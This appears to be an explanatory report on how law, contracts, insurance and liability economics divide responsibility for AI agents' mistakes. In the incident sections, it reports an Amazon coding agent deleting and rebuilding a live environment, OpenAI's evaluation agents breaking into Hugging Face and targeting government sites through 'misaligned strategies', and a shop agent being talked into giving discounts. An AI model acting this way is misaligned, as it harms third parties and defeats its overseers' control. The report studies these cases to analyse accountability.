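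Article 26 requires the deployer, the company using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the system's automatic records for at least six months if it controls them. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

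These duties leave the deployer considerable freedom. Article 26 sets no maximum workload and expressly lets the company organize its own staff and resources. Suppose a recruitment agency uses AI to rank 2,000 applications a day and assigns one trained employee to oversee it. The employee has the authority to reject any ranking, but in an eight-hour day has only about 14 seconds for each application. A regulator might decide that the employee lacks the necessary support, but the agency could argue that it has met every stated requirement.

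The EU's trading rules are stricter on this point, requiring enough staff and a second monitor independent of the trader. The AI Act requires a second person only in narrow cases, mainly when an AI system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces.

Companies also have more time before any of this becomes compulsory, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery.

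### Do the oversight duties suit AI agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argued that the Act rests on assumptions that do not hold for agents. The Act was written for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and for separate companies with clearly defined roles. An agent can choose new tools and change its approach during a long series of actions. The company that supplies the underlying model may know little about how others use it, and the company that deploys the agent may know little about how the model behaves.

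They also pointed out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They opened with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into large discounts. When the Wall Street Journal tried a later version, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Running a vending machine is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not apply to an agent like this. The same would be true of many agents that write software or place orders for a business, even if they could cause much larger losses.

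Even where the duties apply, a supervisor may be unable to exercise the control that Article 14 describes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's professional messages an hour. If it handles 40 and each takes a minute to check, the researcher spends 40 minutes of every hour supervising an agent meant to save time. If the researcher checks only weekly summaries, the agent may already have revealed unpublished work to a journalist by the time they read one.

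Baum and colleagues proposed that people should exercise much of their control before the agent starts. The researcher would give it rules and values to follow and specify when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the researcher would inspect what it did and improve the rules. Baum and colleagues argued that this could count as human oversight under Article 14. Developers in the interview study already supervised their agents in a similar way.

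This reading would make the law easier to follow, but it would also change who does the most important part of supervision. The researcher in the example both sets the rules and bears the consequences. In a large company, a manager may write the rules while an employee watches the agent and answers its requests. If the rules don't mention confidential documents, the employee may have no warning before the agent sends one.

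Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the rules should be morally responsible for the results, even without being at fault, because that person could have taken precautions earlier. By that reasoning, the manager should answer for the missing rule, and the employee only for what they had a chance to prevent. The argument concerns moral responsibility, and the AI Act does not itself make anyone pay compensation on this basis.

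### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Regulators enforce the AI Act through fines and orders, so people who suffer losses have to seek compensation under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, allows some of these claims. Member states have to bring it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date.

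Under the directive, a maker must compensate anyone injured by its defective product, even if the maker was not negligent. The maker can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under its control. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the defect exists, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), noted that courts assessing a product must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

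A supervisor's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes an injured bystander, but a court can reduce the payment if the injured person made the mistake. Suppose a defective AI controller overheats a building's boiler, an employee of the building's owner ignores the alarm, and a tenant suffers €300,000 of harm. The tenant can claim the full amount from the controller's maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the owner. In the Benavides case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of the victims' compensation.

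The directive protects only individuals and covers only certain harms, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer database, the company cannot use the directive to recover its lost revenue. Knight Capital's trading losses would not have qualified either, even if another company had written the software.

Victims who want compensation from the deployer generally have to rely on national law and may have to prove that the company was careless. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Blycha and colleagues called it an open question whether the law should make deployers of agents liable even when they are not at fault. They warned that companies unable to insure against that liability might avoid using agents.

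Neither the AI Act nor the directive gives employees who supervise AI a special immunity. Under the Act, the deployer pays the fines, so an employee ordinarily does not, but an employer could still dismiss an employee for missing a fault. Someone who works alone can be both deployer and supervisor. For example, a self-employed recruiter who uses AI to rank job applicants would personally have to meet the deployer's duties and pay any fine for breaking them.

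| Rules | Who builds in limits | Who staffs and empowers supervision | What the supervisor must do | Who pays | Supervisor's personal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | The broker | The broker, with no set staffing level | The rule sets no specific duty to intervene | The broker | Discipline under other securities rules |
| EU trading regulation | The trading firm, even if it buys the software | The trading firm, with enough skilled staff and an independent second monitor | Monitor trading in real time and respond promptly | The trading firm, which may recover money from a vendor under their contract | Penalties if a national regulator finds the person responsible for a breach |
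| UK Senior Managers Regime | The firm, with a named executive taking reasonable steps | The firm, with a named executive taking reasonable steps | Act with due skill, care and diligence | The firm, while an executive can also receive a personal fine | A fine or ban for breaking the conduct rules |
| German Road Traffic Act | The maker | The owner | Approve safe maneuvers, switch off the system when necessary and respond to the car's signals | The owner's insurer, without proof of fault up to a limit | Claims for proven negligence, which insurance must cover, and criminal charges |
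| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised self-driving entity | The licensed operator, if the car has no user-in-charge | A user-in-charge must take over after a transition demand | The car's insurer, which can recover money from whoever was responsible | Immunity for a user-in-charge while the car drives itself, but none for staff in a control room |
| EU AI Act and Product Liability Directive | The provider | The deployer | Carry out the oversight that the deployer assigns | The maker for harm from a defective product, and otherwise whoever is liable under national law | Dismissal or a negligence claim, and fines for a self-employed deployer |

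## How do companies that run AI agents divide responsibility today?

Many AI agents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk uses, and even where the Act applies, a company can largely organize supervision as it likes. Companies therefore have to decide for themselves who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and their managers disagree about who should be.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), asking who should answer when an AI system makes a "consequential" error. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, and similar shares chose that employee's manager and the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* About 10 percent chose the vendor, and roughly as many were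 unsure.

The employee in this question is the agent's supervisor, while the employee's manager and the risk team both help decide how the company uses the agent. So about half of the leaders held management responsible, twice as many as chose the supervisor. They may have disagreed partly because they understood "responsible" differently. A leader who chose the risk team may have been thinking of who should have set limits beforehand, and one who chose the employee may have been thinking of who typed the faulty instruction.

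An even split among 1,000 leaders also doesn't prove that any one company is confused, because each company could have its own clear rule. However, Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior executives who was responsible, they most often said they had never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

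British business leaders answered differently when the research company GWI asked who is responsible if a decision based on AI goes wrong. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 34 percent said responsibility was shared, 23 percent chose the organization, 22 percent the AI provider and 20 percent the employee. The proportion choosing the provider was about twice that in the Wharton survey, but the two results are hard to compare because GWI asked about decisions that people make with AI's help. "Shared" is an incomplete answer, because a company still has to decide who will stop an agent outside working hours.

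National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* gives employers simpler legal advice, which is to make clear that responsibility falls on the employee who deployed the agent for the task. A manager then knows whom to ask first, but the rule fits less well if someone else chose the agent, gave it access to customer data and set the employee's workload.

### How much agents may do alone

Wharton also asked how much freedom companies give their agents. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48 percent of the managers let AI do the work but require a person's approval before it takes effect. Another 35 percent use it for suggestions or drafts and leave the decision to a person, and 17 percent let it act autonomously while people monitor it or check a sample of its work. Requiring approval resembles level 5 on the scale of automation, while autonomous action resembles level 7 or above, where the supervisor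 can no longer veto each action.

Other surveys suggest much more autonomy. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 54 to 59 percent of 3,600 decision-makers, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. The consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders for *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), and 41 percent said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21 percent of organizations and sign contracts at 19 percent.

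These results can all be true. A company that requires approval for most work but lets one agent sign contracts could look cautious in Wharton's survey and permissive in EY's. The survey that Help Net Security described also counted older kinds of automation, such as software that copies data between forms. In every survey, managers reported what they believed their systems were doing, which may differ from what the systems had permission to do.

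Companies' plans may also be changing quickly. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reported on surveys of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. A drop this large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered. The figures also combine current practice with plans, so they don't show how many companies actually withdrew permission from their agents.

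Leaving the decision to a person protects a company only if that person checks the AI's output. Only 29 percent of GWI's respondents said they verified AI output most of the time, and 31 percent said they checked it occasionally. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 45 percent believed their staff used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable.

ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* describes a trial at the security company eSentire in which 45 security analysts asked OpenAI's GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions over ten months, mostly to interpret technical data or edit text. They asked for an explicit recommendation in only 4 percent of the questions, so they mostly made the judgments themselves. But these were specialists using a model to answer questions, and employees may behave differently with an agent that offers to finish the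 whole job.

### A named owner for each agent

One way to divide responsibility is to put a named person in charge of each agent. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* described an owner with the authority to change the agent's work or suspend it. Most of the people recommending this in the article were executives, several of them at software vendors, so their support is not evidence that it works. Naming an owner does help other staff know whom to call.

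Many companies do not know how they divide responsibility for AI agents. The software company Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025, and a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. ITPro also cited a 2025 Wharton study in which a third of companies had no individual role accountable for AI. Even a company with a chief AI officer may have no one who knows what its customer-service agent did on a given day.

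An agent can keep repeating a mistake while people look for its owner. Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, told Bloomberg about an employee at a large US retailer who used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the employee's instructions led the agent to wrongly tell over 18,000 people within six hours that their orders had been canceled or refunded, Entrepreneur reported. At that rate, about 50 messages a minute, another 1,500 customers would receive a false message while a colleague spent 30 minutes finding the agent's owner. Teramind sells employee-monitoring software, and outsiders cannot easily check the story because Walter did not name the retailer.

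An owner also needs a way to stop the agent. In EY's survey, 65 percent of organizations said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and only 52 percent monitored most or all of their agents live. At the other organizations, an owner may have the duty to stop an agent but no quick way to do it, and may first hear of a fault from a customer.

EY compared organizations that could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most of their agents with those that could not. Among organizations where an agent had taken an incorrect action, 77 percent of those with all three abilities stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of the others. EY cautioned that this was a correlation. Only 6 percent of the organizations, or about 105, had these abilities, and they may have been better run in other ways. EY also has a commercial interest, because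 it advises companies on managing AI.

An agent can also lose its owner when that employee moves to another team, yet keep its access to the company's systems. Some agents never have an owner because managers don't know about them. In Help Net Security's article, 31 percent of the decision-makers reported unapproved AI tools in use. Among companies that had adopted AI quickly, 25 percent reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

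### Approval for risky actions

Approving every action is impractical when an agent takes many small ones. Reviewing the retailer's 18,000 emails at 10 seconds each would have taken a person 50 hours. Companies can instead let an agent handle routine work and require approval only for actions they consider risky. The supervisor then has fewer requests to read and can give each one more thought.

Whether a person reviews an action depends on how the company defines a risky one. Walter described another case, in which a marketing employee at a US electronics company used AI to set and post prices. A mistake in the instructions put one of the company's main devices on sale at 85 percent off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. A rule requiring approval for any discount above 30 percent would have sent that price to a person before customers saw it.

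The same kind of rule would probably have missed the retailer's emails. A single message confirming a refund is routine, and the harm came from sending thousands of them. To catch that mistake, the company would have needed a rule about quantity, such as one requiring approval before a new agent sends its first 100 messages. Whoever writes the rules has to foresee what form a mistake will take, because supervisors can only refuse actions that reach them.

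Approval also shifts recorded responsibility to the supervisor, because clicking "approve" gives the company evidence that a particular person accepted the action, even if that person had little basis for judging it. Tony Bader, a technology company's chief operating officer, argued in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that the person who approves may control little of the decision, because AI has already ranked the options and chosen which evidence to show. For example, a recruiter who approves a shortlist of five from 200 applicants never sees the other 195. Bader gave no measurements, but his argument fits the finding that a person with no independent information contributes little to the result. Anthropic's test with planted commands suggested that frequent requests weaken approval further.

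### Amazon and senior sign-off

Software companies have long asked a second engineer to review important changes. Amazon tightened this practice after an outage linked to Kiro, its AI coding agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a live system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and customers lost a service for 13 hours.

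Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the damage was limited to a tool for tracking cloud costs in one part of China. Afterwards it added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague for access to live systems.

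Amazon's explanation is plausible, because the agent could not have deleted the environment without permission to do so. But "user error" covers decisions by several people. An engineer let the agent proceed, and someone else had granted permissions that were too broad or failed to notice them. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it. Those were management decisions, and Amazon responded by changing its rules as well as its engineers' training. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an interest in keeping the tool from being blamed.

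In March, after several outages at Amazon's retail business, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers there would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how much AI had contributed to the outages. Senior approval gives the final check to someone more likely to recognize a dangerous change.

Requiring a senior engineer's sign-off also concentrates work on that person. Suppose five engineers each make 10 changes a day with an agent's help, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. The senior engineer would need 25 hours a day to review them all. With only four hours, the engineer would have less than five minutes for each change and would have to skim most of them or let them wait. Sign-off therefore works best if the company limits it to changes that could do serious damage. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already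 struggled to review large amounts of code they had not written, and seniority does not remove that difficulty.

### Checking a sample

The companies that give agents the most freedom may check only some of the work. Sampling can be effective, but it lets a predictable number of mistakes through first. If a reviewer checks a random share s of an agent's actions, then:

Average number of faulty actions up to the first one checked = 1 / s

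A reviewer who checks 1 percent of an AI agent's actions will come across the first mistake after an average of 100 mistakes have occurred. This average is the same however rare mistakes are, but rarer mistakes take longer to reach 100. Before the reviewer sees the problem, the company loses about $500 if each mistake costs $5, or about $5 million if each is a $50,000 payment made in error.

The formula assumes that the reviewer checks each sampled action immediately and always recognizes a mistake. A reviewer who recognizes only half of the mistakes will let through 200 on average. Timing can matter even more. If every message the retailer sent was wrong, at 50 emails a minute, someone who continuously checked 1 percent would have seen a false one after about two minutes, while someone who checked a batch at the end of the day would have seen one only after all 18,000 had gone out.

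A company can set different review rates for different actions, such as 1 percent of emails, 20 percent of small refunds and every payment above $1,000. The supervisor is then responsible for checking the sample properly, which is a narrower duty and easier to define. Whoever chose the rates has already accepted the mistakes that occur outside the sample.

### How OpenAI answered for its own agents

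In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published that August, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI, which was supposed to be supervising the agents, found that they had probably been responsible only on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

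OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes the company as calling the attack "the most severe activity of this kind" it had identified from its models. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model it used only internally, and to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The law firm also writes that OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website with health information, and mentions reports of attempts against US government agencies. OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties.

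OpenAI was less definite about an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The attack forced RubyGems to pause new registrations. Independent researchers connected it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents do not always carry reliable identification, so a victim may need outside help to find out which company should answer for an agent.

In August, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The Associated Press reported that by September 25 OpenAI had paused other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, and that the company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had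 also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

These steps took OpenAI time and may have reduced its revenue, but they differ from accepting legal liability. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued the company under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. OpenAI is contesting that case and defends itself by citing its technical report, its slower development and the model it held back. Florida's attorney general separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party had approved.

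Amazon blamed its failure on a user's permissions, not on the AI, and so added reviews by people. OpenAI stopped training because, it said, its models had adopted bad strategies. Neither explanation moves responsibility outside the company, because each company had built the agent, decided how to use it and employed the people who were supposed to watch it. A business that buys its agents can try to pass part of the loss to the vendor, and the vendor can try to pass it back.

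### What contracts with AI vendors cover

Vendors use three kinds of contract terms to limit what they might have to pay. A disclaimer makes the customer responsible for certain losses. A cap sets the most the vendor will pay. An indemnity requires one party to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues.

In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped most claims at the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also left customers to judge whether the AI's output suited their purpose, with human review where appropriate. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent that deletes a database and causes a $2 million loss. Even if the vendor is entirely at fault, such a cap would leave the company to bear at least $1.94 million.

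At least one large provider has since gone further. Its updated commercial terms make a business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake, according to Dickinson Wright, which did not name the provider. Courts do not always enforce such a term as written. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) quoted Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, who warned that some vendors ask customers to indemnify them and advised companies to negotiate. A large bank may be able to negotiate, but a shop with four employees usually has to accept the standard terms or find another product.

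Terms like these may require more human review than the customer can do. An agent that sends 50 emails a minute is useful because nobody has to read them all. If the contract leaves review to the customer, the vendor can argue after a failure that the customer should have checked the agent's work, much as a company can argue that its employee should have.

A contract binds only its parties, so it cannot stop an injured outsider from suing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answer, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed.

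If the electronics company's device normally cost $1,000, honoring an 85 percent discount on all 700 orders would cost the company $850 an order, or $595,000 in total. The company might get out of some of the sales by arguing that customers must have recognized an obvious mistake. If it could not, how much it could recover from the AI vendor would depend on their contract. It would probably recover nothing, since the mistake was in the employee's instructions.

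Vendors can also face claims directly. Dickinson Wright cited *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim that a vendor of AI hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. On October 1, 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack into other systems. If Congress passed it, a vendor could still ask a customer to repay some civil damages, but could not transfer a criminal conviction by contract.

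### Insurance for AI errors

A company that cannot pass a loss to its vendor may try to claim it on insurance. Many business policies do not mention AI, so a policy written for ordinary accidents or professional errors might cover an agent's mistake. Insurers have begun to exclude such claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI in policies that protect directors and professionals.

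An exclusion can leave a company without cover it thinks it has. Suppose a builder's merchant has a liability policy and starts using an AI agent to advise customers on materials. The agent recommends the wrong bracket, a shelf collapses and a customer is hurt. If the policy contains the new exclusion, the insurer may refuse the claim, although it might have paid if an employee had given the same advice.

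Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer has to assess the tool before it can price such a policy. If a chatbot answers 95 percent of questions correctly in tests and its accuracy later falls to 85 percent, the company has evidence that the tool failed. A mistake within the expected 5 percent might not be covered.

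This kind of cover depends on distinguishing an AI error from a human one. The retailer's agent appears to have followed faulty instructions, so an insurer could argue that the tool worked and the mistake was the employee's. Amazon drew the same distinction after its outage. A company might therefore need one policy for AI failures and another for employees' mistakes, with no gap in coverage between them. Even then, the insurance would ordinarily pay the company or the people it harmed, not an employee who lost their job over the mistake.

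## Which division of losses gives each party a reason to prevent them?

Contracts and insurance determine who pays for an agent's mistake, which affects how much each party gains by preventing one. A vendor that never has to pay for a deleted database saves nothing by making deletion harder. Economists who study accident law therefore judge a liability rule largely by the precautions it leads people to take.

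Suppose a company runs an automated payment system with a 4 percent chance each year of a fault that costs outsiders $100 million. The expected loss is $4 million a year. The designer, the manager and the operator can each take one precaution:

| Precaution | Who can take it | Yearly cost | Chance of the fault afterwards | Yearly saving in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit built into the system | Designer | $1 million | 1% | $3 million |
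| A second supervisor | Manager | $500,000 | 2% | $2 million |
| Extra care on duty | Operator | $50,000 in time and effort | 3.8% | $200,000 |

Each precaution would be worth its cost if it were the only one.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the field much of its vocabulary, including the phrase "cheapest cost avoider", as Coleman noted in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) says the law should aim for the lowest possible sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. The law should therefore place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply or, if nobody knows who that is, on whoever can most easily bargain with the right party to get them to act.

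The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can achieve the lowest total of prevention costs and expected losses. The operator's extra care costs only $50,000 but leaves an expected loss of $3.8 million, for a total of $3.85 million a year. The designer's limit costs $1 million but brings the total down to $2 million. The designer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though a second supervisor saves more for each dollar spent.

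The parties can also combine precautions. Suppose each one cuts whatever chance remains in the same ratio as before, so that the limit leaves a quarter of it, a second supervisor leaves half and extra care leaves 95 percent:

| Precautions in place | Chance of the fault | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Extra care | 3.8% | $3.8 million | $50,000 | $3.85 million |
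| Second supervisor | 2% | $2 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| Second supervisor and extra care | 1.9% | $1.9 million | $550,000 | $2.45 million |
| Limit | 1% | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Limit and extra care | 0.95% | $950,000 | $1.05 million | $2 million |
| Limit and second supervisor | 0.5% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| All three | 0.475% | $475,000 | $1.55 million | $2.025 million |

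Once the limit is in place, a second supervisor costs $500,000 and saves $500,000, so hiring one only breaks even. The operator's extra care also breaks even if the limit is the only other precaution. If the company has also hired the second supervisor, extra care saves only $25,000, which is less than it costs. Without the limit, both human precautions are clearly worthwhile. The right choice for the manager and the operator therefore depends on what the designer has already done, and they can make it only if they know whether the limit exists and works.

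The fixed ratios are a simplification. The second supervisor adds nothing if they would notice only the oversized payments that the limit already blocks. One who notices the faults that get past the limit could be worth much more than the table suggests.

In practice nobody knows such figures precisely, so bargaining matters. A company that had to pay the whole loss would gain by paying the designer anything up to $3 million a year for the limit. If bargaining were free and everyone were fully informed, the parties would reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them initially bore the loss. Calabresi and Melamed treated that as a useful starting point that no one assumes in practice. Thousands of strangers who might lose money to a payment system cannot negotiate with a software company they have never heard of. The deploying company, however, already has a contract with the designer and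 employs the operator.

### When several parties can take care

Splitting each loss equally can lead to worse precautions than placing it on one party. Suppose, leaving the operator aside, that the designer and the company each pay half of any loss, however careful they were. If the designer leaves out the limit, a second supervisor saves the company $1 million a year for $500,000, so the company hires one. The designer then pays half of a $2 million expected loss, or $1 million.

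If the designer builds the limit, it pays $1 million for the limit and half of the remaining $1 million expected loss, or $1.5 million in total. The designer does better by leaving the limit out, although this raises the two parties' combined cost from $2 million to $2.5 million. The company could offer the designer money to build the limit, since it would save the company $1 million a year, but only if the company knew enough about the software to ask for it.

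A negligence rule can remove this problem. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less than due care, meaning the care it should have taken. Suppose a court would find the designer careless for omitting the limit and make it pay the whole loss. Without the limit, the designer would expect to pay $2 million even after the company has hired a second supervisor, so building the limit for $1 million is cheaper. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) relied on a well-known general version of this result, that each party has a reason to meet its standard of care if courts set that standard at the best level given that the others meet theirs.

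Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguished how carefully people do something from whether they do it at all. Both affect risk, since even a careful driver adds some risk by taking another trip. Under a negligence rule, a company that has met the standard of care pays nothing for faults, so it has no reason to run its payment system less often. Guerra and colleagues drew on Shavell's 1980 theorem that only the party that bears the loss when everyone has been careful has a reason to reduce risk in ways a court cannot check.

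That seems to mean only one party can have the full incentive. Guerra and colleagues described a later proposal by Shavell for automated vehicles that could avoid this problem by having those liable pay damages to the state. Because the payment doesn't have to match what victims receive, the law could in principle charge more than one party for the whole loss. In the example, a designer facing the whole loss would save at least $1.5 million a year by building the limit, whatever the company did. Guerra and colleagues objected that victims would receive no compensation under such a rule and would have little reason to sue.

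### The judgment-proof problem

All of these incentives depend on people being able to pay. Suppose the law makes only the operator liable, and the operator owns $200,000. Even a $100 million judgment would take only that $200,000, so the operator's expected payment is 4 percent of $200,000, or $8,000 a year. Extra care would cost $50,000 and lower the expected payment by only $400, to $7,600, so the operator doesn't take it. The designer and the company owe nothing, so they save nothing by acting and don't take their precautions either, even though all three precautions were worth their cost.

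Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this affects companies too. His example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant it would not build if it had to pay for all the harm. In the payment example, a company with $20 million in assets expects to pay at most $800,000 a year for a fault whose expected harm to outsiders is $4 million a year. If the system earns $2 million a year before those payments, the company gains by running it, even though the expected harm is twice what the system earns.

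Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, where a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under strict liability, care only makes paying less likely. Under negligence, due care removes the liability entirely, so the party gains more by taking it. The table gives the assets a party would need before each precaution, on its own, saved that party money:

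| Precaution | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $33.3 million | $25 million |
| Second supervisor | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Extra care | $25 million | $1.25 million |

Under strict liability, extra care lowers the chance of paying by only 0.2 percentage points, and 0.2 percent of $25 million is $50,000. Under negligence, it lowers the chance from 4 percent to zero, and 4 percent of $1.25 million is also $50,000. An operator with $200,000 has far less than either $25 million or $1.25 million.

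The negligence figures assume that a careless operator pays for any fault, even though extra care would have prevented only one fault in 20. If the court required proof that care would have prevented this particular fault, the incentive would shrink to roughly what it is under strict liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argued that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care takes money rather than effort. One reason is that if an accident happened, a party close to ruin would lose that money anyway. In this example the effect is small because the fault is rare.

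Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem, because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could owe $100,000, so seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that person would never have borne. The operator in the payment example could not afford full cover, because a fair premium would be $4 million a year.

A law could require everyone who runs a risky system to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell pointed out that this excludes some people who should be allowed to run one. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm but have an expected loss of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay $100,000. Regulators can also order a precaution, but they have to know which one, and a company that complies still has no reason to run the system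 less. Criminal penalties can influence people who have no money to lose, but imprisonment is costly to society.

### Why employers pay for employees' errors

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The victim can then collect from the operator, from the employer, which has more money, or from both, up to the amount of the loss in total.

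Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, explained what happens without it. A company gains whenever its employee is liable for more than the employee can pay. The expected gain is the unpaid part of the loss multiplied by its probability:

0.04 × ($100 million − $200,000) = $3.992 million a year

That amount is a cost of running the payment system, but outsiders bear it. The system looks cheaper than it is, so the company overuses it, and competitors may copy the arrangement. A company could even choose operators because they have little money. Under employer liability, a company that can pay has to count the full $4 million, which gives it a reason to hire the second supervisor or, better, to pay the designer for the limit.

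Employers can also usually bear the risk better. An operator could lose everything they own over one mistake, so a cautious person would demand higher pay to accept that risk. A large company can spread occasional losses over many employees and shareholders and often insure more cheaply than each employee could.

The company still has to persuade the operator to take care, and the cost of doing so depends on what the company can observe. If it can observe the extra care, it can pay $50,000 for it and withhold the money if the operator doesn't do the work. If it can observe only whether the fault happens, it might offer a bonus for every year without one. Extra care raises the chance of earning the bonus from 96 to 96.2 percent, so the bonus would have to be $25 million to justify $50,000 of effort.

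Automated systems can make the operator's work easier to observe because they record alarms, responses and approvals. But a record of clicks is an imperfect measure of attention, and someone has to review it. Uber filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Employer liability gives the company a financial reason to check, which it would lack if only the driver had to pay.

An employer that pays can often demand the money back from the employee, but Sykes cited evidence, most of it from the 1940s and 1950s, that employers very rarely do so. Suing costs money, and the employee seldom has much. He also accepted that it would matter little whether the employee or the employer was liable if employees could pay in full and could easily agree with their employers on who bears the loss. Neither condition is likely for an operator who can lose $100 million. Employer liability helps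 much less if the company cannot pay the damages either, and a self-employed person running AI agents has no employer to hold liable.

### Four liability rules

The table compares four ways of dividing losses. In the example, an expected loss of $1 million a year remains after the designer builds the limit, and someone has to bear it.

| Rule | Who bears the loss if everyone took due care | What a court has to judge | What the rule encourages least |
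|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The outsiders who suffered it | The care of each party they sue | Research and restraint that a court cannot check |
| Strict liability of the maker | The designer | Whether the system caused the loss | Care by the company and its operator |
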